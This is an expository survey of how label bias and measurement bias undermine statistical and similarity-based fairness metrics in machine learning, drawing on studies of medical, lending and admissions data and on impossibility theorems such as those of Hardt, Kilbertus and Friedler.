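Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, did this in eight settings. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, trained ordinary models on the result, and tested them on the original labels. They also measured how well the inputs revealed group membership, using the AUC. This is the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Four of the settings show the pattern:

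| Data and disadvantaged group | AUC for group membership | Gap in true positive rate, original labels | Gap with 20% of positives changed | Gap with all positives changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.998 | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| Income data, women | 0.93 | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
| COMPAS, African Americans | 0.69 | 17 points | 21 points | 15 points |
| Employment data, ethnic minorities | 0.68 | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

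The damage was large when the inputs revealed group membership and statistically insignificant in the two settings where they revealed it least. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a similar result for medical images, in an experiment where 25% of the positive cases in one group had negative labels. When the AUC for predicting group membership was below 0.9, the models lost no significant accuracy on correctly labelled test images. The paper's explanation is that a model learns a separate, faulty rule for the mislabelled group if it can tell the groups apart, but otherwise learns one rule for everyone, so the correct labels in the other group compensate for the errors.

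An auditor's metrics may look best when the faulty label has done the most harm. A model that learns the faulty rule, like the hospital's first model, makes predictions that agree with the faulty records, so its calibration looks good. A model that learns one rule for everyone, like the hospital's second model, still selects people whose need was unrecorded, and the auditor counts them as false positives.

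More data from the affected group would not necessarily help. Ceccon and colleagues found that, with the original labels, removing the disadvantaged group from the training data barely changed the gap in most settings. When they changed 20% of that group's positive labels, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight settings, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

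The tests in those experiments used the original labels, which an auditor would not have. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld et al., 2018) instead calculated the metrics on the biased labels. Its data covered 129,993 Americans, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services. The unbiased label was positive for anyone scoring at least 0.5. For the biased label, the threshold was 0.3 for white people and 0.7 for Black people. The study also created a biased sample, in which white people with high scores were more likely to appear than white people with low scores. This gave four datasets: one with no added bias, one with biased labels, one with a biased sample, and one with both.

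They trained a model on each dataset and applied six metrics, including the gaps in true and false positive rates and the ratio of selection rates. The first experiment used only data on white people and assigned race labels at random, so the two "races" had the same true rate of positive outcomes. All six metrics were lowest for the dataset with no added bias, and most of them rose by about the same amount whether the label or the sample was biased.

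The second experiment used the original population, in which 54% of white people and 12% of Black people scored at least 0.5. Every metric showed substantial bias even in the dataset to which the researchers had added none, and adding label bias hardly changed most of the readings. The researchers could see this only because they had the unbiased dataset for comparison. An auditor has just one dataset and cannot tell how much of a reading comes from a real difference between the groups. Hinnefeld and Mammo call detecting label bias in this situation extremely challenging, and recommend that auditors first establish what true rates they expect. Their ground truth was imperfect too, because the scores came from an earlier model.

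*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses a dataset with labelling errors that people actually made, whereas the researchers in the experiments above chose who would get a wrong label. Annotators predicted whether students would pass an exam, after researchers had primed them in a way that biased their predictions against male students. The dataset also contains the exam results. Existing methods for reducing bias appeared to perform better than the paper's own method, which models the bias explicitly, when scored on the annotators' labels, but they performed worse when scored on the exam results.

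### Enforcing fairness on the wrong label

Developers also use the metrics to correct their models, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group to equalize true positive rates. If the label is biased, the correction equalizes the wrong quantity. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* demonstrates this with simulated loan applications. In the simulation, men and women are equally creditworthy, but bank clerks are more lenient with men who miss a repayment deadline, so men have better repayment records.

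Each applicant has a true creditworthiness S, which depends on their financial resources and neighbourhood but not on their sex. The bank records a distorted version of it:

recorded creditworthiness = S − βA + random error

where A is 1 for women and 0 for men, and β sets the strength of the bias. The true outcome is positive if S exceeds a threshold, and the recorded outcome is positive if the recorded creditworthiness exceeds the same threshold. The simulation covered 100,000 applicants. Two thirds of them served to train a model on the recorded outcome, with sex among its inputs, and the rest served to test it against the true outcome.

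Without bias, the model was 86% accurate and accepted 43% of applicants of each sex. As β increased, the model became less accurate and more unfair to women. Its scores remained calibrated against the recorded outcome, but they underestimated how many women were truly creditworthy. Adjusting the thresholds to equalise true positive rates, false positive rates or predictive values did not fix this, because each adjustment relied on the recorded outcome. A bank that made one of these adjustments would see parity in its data and wrongly conclude that the model was fair.

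Removing sex from the inputs worked, and so did enforcing demographic parity. Neither correction uses the recorded outcome, although the model still learned from it. But both depended on convenient features of the simulation. Removing sex worked because resources and neighbourhood carried no information about sex, so the model had no other way to learn the clerks' bias. In a related simulation of college admissions, where the bias was in an input, removing the protected attribute reduced accuracy and created unfairness on every metric.

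Demographic parity worked because the bias lowered every woman's recorded creditworthiness by the same amount. The ranking of women stayed the same apart from random error, so a lower threshold for women selected the right ones. In a second version of the simulation, the clerks were stricter with women whose resources were below the median and more lenient with women above it. Enforcing demographic parity still equalized acceptance rates but barely improved the other metrics measured against the true outcome, because the bias had changed the ranking of women and moving a threshold cannot correct that.

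### When demographic parity raises an alarm

Demographic parity is the only one of the five metrics that does not use the recorded outcome, so it can detect some cases of label bias that the other four miss. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 patients in each group needed care, but the hospital recorded 40 admissions in group 0 and 30 in group 1. A model that predicted those admissions perfectly would have no errors against the label, so it would satisfy the other four metrics, but it would violate demographic parity because it would predict admission for 40% of group 0 and 30% of group 1.

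The same gap would appear if the records were correct and the groups really differed in need. It could also come from errors in the inputs, or from a model that fits one group badly. Demographic parity compares only two percentages, so it cannot separate these causes. A gap indicates label bias only if the auditor has some other reason to believe that the groups have equal need and can rule out the other explanations.

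Equal selection rates do not rule out label bias either. In the 2,000-patient example, the true rate of need was 80% in group 1 and 40% in the other group, but under-recording in group 1 made the rates look equal. The model selected 38% of each group and so passed the test of equal selection rates.

Enforcing demographic parity on the original algorithm in the American care management programme would have taken places away from Black patients, who already had too few given their health. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so they qualified at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. Someone looking only at selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. But Black patients in the sample were sicker on average, with 1.90 active chronic conditions compared with 1.20 for white patients. In the simulated programme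 without the health gap, 46.5% of those who qualified were Black, and Black patients qualified at more than six times the rate of white patients.

### Detecting a distorted label from the data

Some researchers reply that auditors can find statistical traces of label bias if they examine the inputs as well as outcomes, decisions and groups. The inputs may contain information about true need that the label misses. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a method called AEquity and test it on the health cost problem that Obermeyer and colleagues described.

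AEquity tests whether people with the same label resemble each other across groups. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each person's data and then tries to reconstruct them. The auditor trains the autoencoder on samples of increasing size and fits a curve to the falling reconstruction error. The method uses the shape of the curve to estimate how many records the network needs to learn the pattern in a given group. The group's AEq value is this estimate on a logarithmic scale. If the AEq values for patients labelled high-risk differ greatly between two groups, the label may apply to different kinds of patient in each.

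Gulamali and colleagues took a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available. Each record had three candidate labels: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. When total costs defined the high-risk patients, the AEq values for Black and white patients differed by 0.47, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. When chronic conditions defined them, the difference was not statistically significant. AEquity thus identified the label that Obermeyer and colleagues had found to be less biased, using a small sample and without training a model to predict any of the labels. Comparing the accuracy of the three prediction models would not have identified that label, because the models were similarly accurate.

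To use AEquity, an auditor must know each person's group and have detailed inputs and several candidate labels for the same people. If every available label has the same flaw, the auditor can only choose among flawed labels. Gulamali and colleagues did not test for label bias in their chest X-ray data because they had no better labels to compare with the existing ones. They also acknowledge that after an auditor uses AEquity to find a distorted label, an expert may have to create a new one, which can be slow and expensive.

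A difference in AEq values does not prove measurement bias either. Two groups of equally sick patients may have different illnesses, and so different data, even if every label is correct. In a national health survey, the study found a larger AEq difference between Black and white participants for death within one year than for death within five years, and cited this as a reason to prefer the five-year label. But death is much easier to record correctly than health need, so the difference may reflect who dies early and from what, rather than recording errors. The study acknowledges that AEquity cannot confirm the cause of a difference when the data contain no information about that cause.

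Other methods work with a single label. Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure that requires no outside data. It compares how well a model separates positive from negative cases within each group and between groups. They expect label errors to make the cases in one group harder to separate. In their experiments, the measure changed when they added label bias. But it is oblivious, because it uses only scores, recorded outcomes and groups. It would be zero for the hospital's two groups with identical records.

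*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) looks for individual labelling errors. An influence function estimates how much a model would change if one training example had more or less weight, and mislabelled examples tend to have unusual influence. The researchers changed 20% of the labels for one class of handwritten digits, and the method found nearly 90% of the errors. In chest X-rays, which are harder to classify, mislabelled images consistently had higher influence scores. Both tests used errors the researchers had added, and wrong labels stand out in handwritten digits because the digits are easy to recognise.

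Confident learning compares each label with the prediction of a model that was not trained on that example. If the model confidently predicts a different label, the method marks the original label as a possible error. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to medical images in which annotators have outlined a lesion or organ. For each group, it calculates how much of the outlined area is in doubt and whether the annotators drew too much or too little. An auditor could then see, for instance, that outlines are looser for patients with darker skin.

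Parikh and colleagues warn that, without independently checked outlines, the result may reflect errors in the model instead, so they treat their analysis of one collection of skin images as exploratory. The experiments on group membership also suggest that if a model can recognise the affected group, it may learn the annotators' errors, and its predictions will then agree with the faulty labels.

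Whether a method that searches the inputs would work for the hospital depends on what the patients' files contain. If the 400 patients in group 1 whose need went unrecorded had seen a family doctor, their diagnoses and blood tests might distinguish them from healthy patients with the same label. If distance had kept them from the family doctor as well as the emergency department, their files would look like those of people who were never ill. The hospital would then have to examine a sample of patients itself to find out how many needed care.

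## Why identical statistics can have different causes

Suppose a lender has correctly recorded every applicant's group, inputs and outcome. Any metric calculated from these records would describe the groups accurately, but it might not show whether a gap between them comes from discrimination.

An observational criterion is any test that depends only on the joint distribution of the recorded variables, meaning how often each combination of values occurs. It therefore gives the same result for any two causal processes that produce the same joint distribution. In some such pairs, one process discriminates and the other does not, so every observational criterion misjudges at least one of the two. The oblivious metrics are observational criteria that ignore the inputs, but the argument also covers tests that use them.

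### Two lenders with the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues support the second and third premises with two constructed scenarios. In both, a lender wants to predict whether applicants from two equally large groups will repay a loan (Y = 1) or default (Y = −1). The groups are coded A = 1 and A = −1 because using −1 instead of 0 shortens the formulas.

In the profiling scenario, the chance of repayment differs between the groups. The lender sees each applicant's financial history, H, which reflects whether the applicant is someone who repays and is otherwise unrelated to group. A motor insurer could use a driving record in the same way. The most accurate score uses both history and group, so two applicants with the same history get different scores if they belong to different groups. A lender that had not recorded group could produce the same effect with an input proxy, such as the languages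 an applicant speaks at home.

In the wealth scenario, an applicant's group affects their wealth, W, and the chance of repayment depends on wealth alone. The most accurate score is wealth, so equally wealthy applicants get the same score whatever their group.

| | Profiling scenario | Wealth scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Order of causes | A → Y → H | A → W → Y |
| Chance of repayment | σ(2A) | σ(2W) |
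| Input | H = Y + noise | W = A + 1 + noise with probability σ(2A), otherwise A − 1 + noise |
| Most accurate score, R* | A + H | W |
| Most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds | H | W − A |

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

A, Y and R* have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, although the causes differ. We can check this by comparing group sizes, then the scores within each group, then the outcomes at each score. The groups are equally large in both scenarios. In the profiling scenario, σ(2) = 88% of group 1 repay. Their scores centre on A + Y = 2, and those of the other 12% centre on 0. In the wealth scenario, 88% of group 1 have wealth centred on 2 and 12% on 0, so the scores have the same distribution. Group −1 is the mirror image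 in both scenarios, with 12% of scores centred on 0 and 88% on −2.

Applicants with the same score are equally likely to repay in both scenarios. For example, at a score of 0.5 in the wealth scenario, the chance of repaying is σ(1) = 73% in either group. In the profiling scenario, an applicant from group 1 with this score has a history of −0.5. The odds of repayment start at 7.4 to 1 for group 1, and a history of H multiplies them by e^(2H), here 0.37, which gives 2.7 to 1, or 73%. An applicant from group −1 with the same score has a history of 1.5, which multiplies the starting odds of 0.135 to 1 by 20 and again gives 2.7 to 1. In general, the odds in the profiling scenario are e^(2A) × e^(2H) = e^(2R*), the same as in the wealth scenario.

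Every statistical metric therefore gives the same reading for both lenders. If they approve applicants with a score above 0, the figures are:

| Both scenarios | Group 1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 88% | 12% |
| Approved | 92% | 8% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 98% | 50% |
| Approved, among those who would default | 50% | 2% |
| Would repay, among those approved | 94% | 75% |

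A lender can satisfy equalized odds by subtracting A from the score. In the profiling scenario, this removes group from the score, leaving only history. In the wealth scenario, it makes the score depend on group, so two applicants from different groups who both have a wealth of 0.5 would score −0.5 and 1.5. A regulator who ordered both lenders to make this correction would therefore introduce group-based scoring at the second.

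Adding the inputs to the data would not help by itself. If an analyst received columns for A, H and W in which W always equals A + H, they could not tell from the numbers alone whether W was a measurement of wealth or a sum calculated from the other two columns. They would also have to know what the columns mean and where they came from.

Someone who judges lenders only by their results could reject the third premise. Both lenders approve 92% of one group and 8% of the other, so that person may consider them equally unfair. They could then judge both lenders by demographic parity, without any causal assumptions. The argument matters to people who think the reason for a gap affects whether it is fair.

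### Berkeley admissions and unresolved discrimination

Hardt and colleagues rely on intuition to claim that the two scenarios differ in fairness. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, replace this intuition with a definition, which they introduce using graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In autumn 1973, the university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women. The statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues compared admission rates within each of the 101 departments and found no significant difference between the sexes, as Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. Women had tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into.

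Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to the easier department and the rest apply to the harder one, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. The university as a whole fails demographic parity, although neither department treats men and women differently. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups.

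In the causal graph, sex influences the choice of department, which influences admission. Sex may also influence admission directly, which the graph would show as an arrow from sex to admission. Kilbertus and colleagues call department choice a resolving variable if we accept its influence on admission as non-discriminatory even though sex affects it. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

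Choosing the resolving variables is a value judgement. Someone who thinks that society had unfairly steered women away from certain subjects might not accept department choice as a resolving variable, and admissions figures could not settle that disagreement. If no variable is resolving, the protected attribute may not influence the decision at all, which is a causal counterpart of demographic parity. If only the true outcome is resolving, the definition becomes a causal counterpart of equalized odds. (The same paper's definition of proxy discrimination works the other way round, and objects only to influence through a proxy.)

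Kilbertus and colleagues' first theorem shows that even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables, no observational criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate score shows unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios, which have the same joint distribution. Suppose everyone accepts wealth as a resolving variable. There is then no unresolved discrimination in the wealth scenario, where group influences the score only through wealth, but there is in the profiling scenario, where group enters the score directly.

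The theorem also covers the corrected score, which is the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds. Suppose now that repayment is the only resolving variable. In the profiling scenario, the corrected score is H, and group influences it only through repayment. In the wealth scenario, the corrected score is W − A, which uses group directly. Both scores satisfy equalized odds, but the one in the wealth scenario shows unresolved discrimination.

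### One table, two explanations

*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar theorem about measures of unexplained disparity. American employment law lets an employer defend a disparity that results from a business necessity, such as the strength a firefighter needs to carry people out of a burning building. Dutta and colleagues call such inputs critical and want to measure non-exempt disparity, the part of the influence of group membership on a decision that the critical inputs do not account for.

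They propose six properties for such a measure. It should be zero if group has no causal influence on the decision or if every input is critical. If no input is critical, it should equal the group's total influence, and it should never rise when more inputs become critical. It should be positive if the decision carries information about group that the critical inputs lack. Finally, it should detect masked disparity, in which a group's influence does not appear in the overall rates because its effects on different people cancel out.

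No observational measure has all six properties. The proof needs only a small example, which we can write as a table about a job advert for programmers:

| Sex | Coding test result | Sees the advert | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | High | Yes | 25% |
| Man | Low | No | 25% |
| Woman | High | No | 25% |
| Woman | Low | Yes | 25% |

If the test is accurate, the model shows the advert to men who can code and women who cannot, which is discriminatory. But the test might be accurate for men and reversed for women, so that women who can code get low results. The model would then correct the test's error and show the advert to everyone who can code. A measure with all six properties would have to be positive in the first case and zero in the second, even though both cases produce the same table.

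In this example, whether the model discriminates depends entirely on measurement bias in the test. Half of each sex sees the advert whether or not the model discriminates, so it passes a check for demographic parity in both cases. It fails the other observational check in both cases, because there is a large gap between men and women with the same test result. Reading the program would not help either, because the rule that combines sex and test result is the same. In the lending example, however, someone with access to the scoring formula could see whether it used group directly.

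Dutta and colleagues add that no observational measure can meet even their full requirement for masked disparity, which also specifies when the measure must be zero. But some observational measures are reliable in one direction. Unique information, for example, is always zero in their framework when group has no causal influence on the decision, so a positive value is evidence of influence. A value of zero is much less informative because the measure misses masked disparity. The framework assumes that the protected attribute shares no causes with the other background factors.

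*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a different impossibility result, that passing a finite list of fairness criteria cannot certify that a system is fair if the two groups' data differ in any way. Some other criterion would detect a difference that the list missed, even when the groups have equal base rates. Adding well-chosen criteria can reduce the largest difference that might remain undetected. In the lending and advert examples, however, adding observational criteria would not help distinguish the two explanations, because every such criterion gives the same result for both.

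### Faithfulness and cancelling effects

A sceptic might reply that such exact matches would be rare coincidences. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their two graphs can produce the same joint distribution only if a condition called faithfulness fails. A distribution is faithful to a causal graph if variables are independent only where the arrangement of arrows makes them so. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, give an example in which it fails:

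- V₂ := 3V₁ + noise
- V₃ := 2V₁ + noise
- V₄ := 3V₃ − 2V₂ + noise

V₁ influences V₄ along two paths. Raising V₁ by 1 adds 6 to V₄ through V₃ and subtracts 6 through V₂. The effects cancel, so V₄ is independent of V₁ although V₁ is one of its causes.

Similarly, in the profiling scenario, group affects repayment directly but does not help predict it among applicants with the same score, because the score already gives group exactly the right weight. At a score of 0.5, for example, both groups have a 73% chance of repaying. In the wealth scenario, the corrected score W − A is independent of group among people who repay, but only because subtracting A offsets the remaining effect of group on wealth.

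Baer and colleagues consider exact cancellation unusual unless someone constructs a variable to produce it. Training a model constructs such a variable. A model that minimises its prediction errors will use group membership, or stand-ins for it, until neither can improve the prediction further. At that point, group membership no longer predicts the outcome among people with the same score. People also create independence deliberately when they correct a model for fairness. Baer and colleagues show that if a lender predicts repayment from credit ratings and wants to satisfy equalized odds, it may have to use race explicitly and add random noise to some groups' scores. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore expect violations of faithfulness to arise naturally when people design predictors.

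Raw inputs are less likely to have this problem, because nobody has tuned them. Suppose an auditor assumes faithfulness and knows that a column contains measured wealth. If group does not predict repayment among equally wealthy applicants, the auditor can conclude that group has no direct effect on repayment, as in the wealth scenario. However, the column's meaning and the faithfulness assumption both come from outside the data. Even with faithfulness, the pattern of independences may fit several causal graphs.

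The examples also depend on other special conditions. The profiling scenario works only if an input results from the outcome, and Baer and colleagues doubt that this is common, since most inputs predate the outcome they are used to predict. The advert example works only if exactly half of people can code. If 60% could, the discriminatory model would show the advert to 60% of men and 40% of women, while the model that corrected the test would show it to 60% of both, so demographic parity would distinguish the two models. A single counterexample proves that no criterion works in every case, but it does not show how often auditors will face the problem.

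### Unrecorded common causes

Identical statistics can have different causes even without exact cancellation if an important variable is missing from the records. The statistician William Kruskal raised this problem with the Berkeley analysis. Bhadane and colleagues explain that comparing men and women within departments can mislead if an unrecorded factor affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission.

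Academic preparation could be such a factor. Suppose a department admits 60% of well-prepared applicants and 20% of the others, regardless of sex. If men apply only when they are well prepared, while half of the women who apply are well prepared, the department will admit 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The same rates could appear if all applicants were equally well prepared and the department favoured men. Without records of preparation, an auditor could not tell these explanations apart, and neither explanation requires effects to cancel each other out.

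Unrecorded preparation can also hide discrimination. Suppose all the women who applied were well prepared but only some of the men were, so that a fair department would admit 60% of the women and 40% of the men. A department that turned away a third of the women it should have admitted would then admit 40% of each sex. Discrimination can stay hidden even if the rates don't match exactly, because an auditor with limited data can only check whether the difference is statistically significant.

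Bhadane and colleagues developed a test that allows for a common cause of this kind. If sex affects admission only through the choice of department, then for every department d

P(applies to d and is admitted | man) + P(applies to d and is rejected | woman) ≤ 1

and the same must hold with the sexes exchanged. The reason is that, with no direct effect of sex, an applicant to a given department would get the same decision as a man or as a woman. The same person therefore cannot count towards both terms. A department that breaks the inequality must be treating men and women differently, provided that the other assumptions in the graph are correct.

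If every department satisfies the inequality, a process without direct discrimination could have produced the data, but this does not rule out discrimination. A department can break the inequality only if its share of all male applicants and its share of all female applicants add up to more than 100%. This is very unlikely when applicants are spread over 101 departments, so passing the test would be weak evidence of fairness at Berkeley.

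### What an outside auditor can conclude

Hardt and colleagues knew of these limits when they proposed equalized odds, and they defend oblivious tests partly because outsiders often can't run any other kind. ProPublica, for example, obtained COMPAS scores for 11,575 defendants, along with their race, criminal histories and later offences, but, as Baer and colleagues note, it did not have the exact inputs or the formula. Even an auditor who has the inputs must interpret them or make causal assumptions about them, and others may reasonably dispute those choices.

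*Causal Humility* (2026) describes the same trade-off between measuring a disparity without fully explaining its causes and relying on a causal model that may be invalid. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that causal fairness metrics may not be identifiable from observational data alone.

Hardt and colleagues recommend using their metric to find and measure possible problems for further investigation, not to prove that a system is fair or unfair. The impossibility theorems support this use. Approval rates of 92% for one group and 8% for the other can accurately describe a lender's decisions, but to infer the cause, an auditor has to add assumptions that rule out the other processes that could have produced the same rates. At Berkeley, equal admission rates within departments would rule out direct discrimination only if no unrecorded factor affected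 both the choice of department and admission, and if no effects cancelled out. Data on more applicants would make the rates more precise but would not make those assumptions more likely to be true.

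## Similarity-based metrics and biased measures of similarity

Statistical metrics compare groups, so a system can satisfy them while treating particular people badly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an auditor but take less care to invite the best ones. A firm could choose weak candidates on purpose, so that their poor results seem to justify rejecting the group in future. It would satisfy demographic parity at the interview stage, but a strong minority candidate who got no interview would have good reason to complain.

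Dwork and colleagues proposed assessing fairness by comparing individuals. Two people who are similar with respect to the task should get similar decisions. Whether this comparison reveals measurement bias depends on how the auditor measures similarity.

### The similarity condition

Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people, x and y, on a measure designed for the task. Let M(x) and M(y) be the probabilities with which the system gives each of them the possible decisions. The condition is

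D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair x and y

where D measures how much the probabilities differ. For a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes.

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives the example of two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores. One applicant's family is less wealthy, but the college considers wealth irrelevant, so the distance between the two applicants is only 0.01. If the system scores one applicant 0.9 and the other 0.7, the difference of 0.2 violates the condition.

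The condition only limits how differently the system may treat people, so giving everyone the same chance always satisfies it. Fleisher objects that a college could pass by rejecting every applicant, including those who would have done well. Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker define the loss and choose the permitted rule with the lowest expected loss. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find that rule.

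A fixed pass mark violates the condition. If applicants with 60 points get in and those with 59 do not, the chance of admission jumps from 0 to 1 between two people who are almost identical. Friedler and colleagues prove more generally that a system that makes only definite decisions must treat some similar people differently, even if the data are accurate, unless it gives everyone the same decision. Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the system decide partly at random, so the chance of admission can rise gradually with the score.

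*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the condition by letting D exceed d by a small constant. It also suggests that a panel of experts could judge the similarity of a small sample of pairs, since nobody can judge them all. But no sample can guarantee that the condition holds for every pair.

### Neighbours, matched pairs and changed group labels

Auditors seldom have a measure designed for the task, so they use simpler tests based on the recorded inputs. Nearest-neighbour consistency compares each person's decision with the decisions for the k people whose inputs are closest:

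consistency = 1 − average of |person's decision − mean decision for their k nearest neighbours|

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant but approves four of their five nearest neighbours. With approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the difference between the applicant's decision and the neighbours' average is 0.8. If everyone gets the same decision as their neighbours, consistency is 1.

In a matched-pairs test, the auditor finds people from different groups with nearly identical records and compares the decisions made about them. Some auditors create the pairs by submitting fictitious applications.

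An auditor with access to the system can also enter the same person's file twice, changing only the protected attribute. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, considers it too permissive to count people as similar only when all their other attributes are identical. A system that ignores the protected attribute passes this test automatically, even if it relies heavily on proxies for it, such as postcodes. A more demanding test compares each person with their counterfactual self, the person they would have been with a different protected attribute. That person might also have had a different postcode, so the comparison needs a causal model.

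### A test that understates one group's ability

Suppose a college admits students based on a test scored from 0 to 100. The test measures ability correctly in group 0 but understates it by 10 points in group 1. The college sets each applicant's chance of admission at their score divided by 100. An auditor measures the distance between two applicants as the difference between their scores, also divided by 100.

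| Applicant | Ability | Test score | Chance of admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 70 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Group 1 | 70 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Group 0 | 60 | 60 | 0.60 |

For every pair of applicants, the difference in their chances equals the distance between them, so the college satisfies the similarity condition. It also passes the simpler tests, because applicants with similar scores have similar chances, applicants matched on score have the same chance, and changing the group label has no effect. But the two applicants with an ability of 70 have different chances, and the one from group 1 has the same chance as someone from group 0 with an ability of 60.

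The college could correct the error by adding 10 points to every score in group 1. Applicants of equal ability would then have equal chances, but the auditor, who approved the biased system, would now find a violation. Two applicants who both scored 60 would be at distance zero, yet the one from group 1 would have a 0.70 chance and the other 0.60. Changing an applicant's group label would also change the result.

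The distances are wrong only when the applicants belong to different groups, because the 10 points cancel out when both belong to group 1.

Dwork and colleagues prove that if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest difference in selection rates that the condition allows between two groups equals the Earthmover distance between them. This is the smallest average distance by which one group's members would have to move for the two groups to have the same distribution.

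If ability has the same distribution in both groups, then the scores in group 1 are all 10 points too low. The Earthmover distance based on scores is 0.10, so the condition allows admission rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points. The college's admission rate for group 1 is lower by exactly that amount. If distances were based on ability, the Earthmover distance would be zero, and the condition would require equal admission rates.

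Demographic parity would reveal the gap that the similarity test missed, though not its cause.

### Two worldviews and a theorem

Friedler and colleagues trace this problem to an assumption about how the construct space, which contains people as they really are, relates to the observed space, which contains their records. Under the worldview they call "what you see is what you get", the two spaces are essentially the same, so records such as test scores and school grades can be used to estimate the true distance between any two people to within a small error.

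Under the worldview "we're all equal", the groups have almost the same distribution in the construct space, so a large difference between their records is a sign of structural bias. On a second reading, the groups may really differ, but only because of circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The decision should then treat the groups as if they were equal.

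Friedler and colleagues prove that the first worldview allows a guarantee of fairness towards the construct. The proof adds up the possible errors. Take two people whose true distance is at most ε. If the records distort distances by at most δ, the recorded distance is at most ε + δ. If the system distorts recorded distances by at most δ′, the two decisions differ by at most

ε + δ + δ′

Suppose the records are accurate to within 0.02 and the system adds at most 0.01 of further distortion. Then the chances of two equally able people differ by at most 0.03. In the college example, the system adds no distortion, but the test distorts distances between groups by 0.10. The theorem still applies, but it guarantees only that equally able applicants' chances differ by at most 0.10.

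The paper then argues that no system can guarantee fairness if there is structural bias in the records. It doesn't prove this as a formal theorem, but the college example shows the difficulty. Suppose the college doesn't know whether its test is accurate or understates group 1's ability by 10 points, and wants equally able applicants to have equal chances in either case. If the test is accurate, a score of 60 must count the same in both groups. If the test is biased, a 60 in group 1 must count the same as a 70 in group 0. To satisfy both requirements, the college would have to give applicants in group 0 the same chance whether they scored 60 or 70. The same reasoning applies to any two scores 10 points apart, so an applicant who scored 20 would have the same chance as one who scored 90.

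The college can avoid this problem if it knows how the test distorts ability. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge this exception, which applies when someone supplies the mapping between the construct and the records.

If the college has no such knowledge but accepts that the groups are equal, it can equalise their results. Another of the theorems shows that this prevents discrimination between groups, in the sense of group skew, provided the groups really are equal. Suppose instead that average ability is 5 points lower in group 1 and the test understates that group's ability by a further 10. Equalising the scores adds 15 points, so an applicant from group 1 with an ability of 65 gets the same chance as one from group 0 with an ability of 70. This is a mistake under the first reading of "we're all equal", but it could be the intended result under the second, because on that reading the 5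 points reflect circumstances that should not count.

Friedler and colleagues conclude that similarity-based and group-based methods require different worldviews. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues instead that the two kinds of fairness do not fundamentally conflict. In the college example, if ability is equally distributed and the college adds the missing 10 points, its system satisfies both demographic parity and the similarity condition based on ability.

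### Who decides which people are similar

Dwork and colleagues could reply that the auditor in the college example used the wrong measure. They wanted the measure to capture who is truly similar or, failing that, to be the best approximation "as agreed upon by society", rather than a distance calculated directly from whatever data are available. They said it should be public and open to revision, and that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

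Dwork and colleagues also discuss correcting the measure by adjusting the distances between groups and leaving those within each group largely unchanged. Some American colleges add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students. One justification is that a score can miss potential a student has had no opportunity to develop, so the strongest students in a disadvantaged group may be more like the strongest students elsewhere than their scores suggest. In the earlier college example, the auditor would add 10 points to group 1's scores before calculating distances, and would then approve the corrected system.

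Dwork and colleagues point out that an auditor can also use their condition to test a system against information that the system never had. If the college assessed a sample of applicants more thoroughly, the auditor could base the distances on those results and find the gap of 0.10. This reply works if someone has found out that the test is biased and by how much, but the similarity condition doesn't provide that information.

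Jacobs and Wallach doubt that society could easily agree on a measure of how similar two people are. They regard this similarity as an essentially contested construct, and think any practical measure of it will probably lack content validity because it must cover many subjective or personal aspects of people's lives. In their view, the phrase "as agreed upon by society" obscures how hard it would be to state and test the assumptions behind such a measure.

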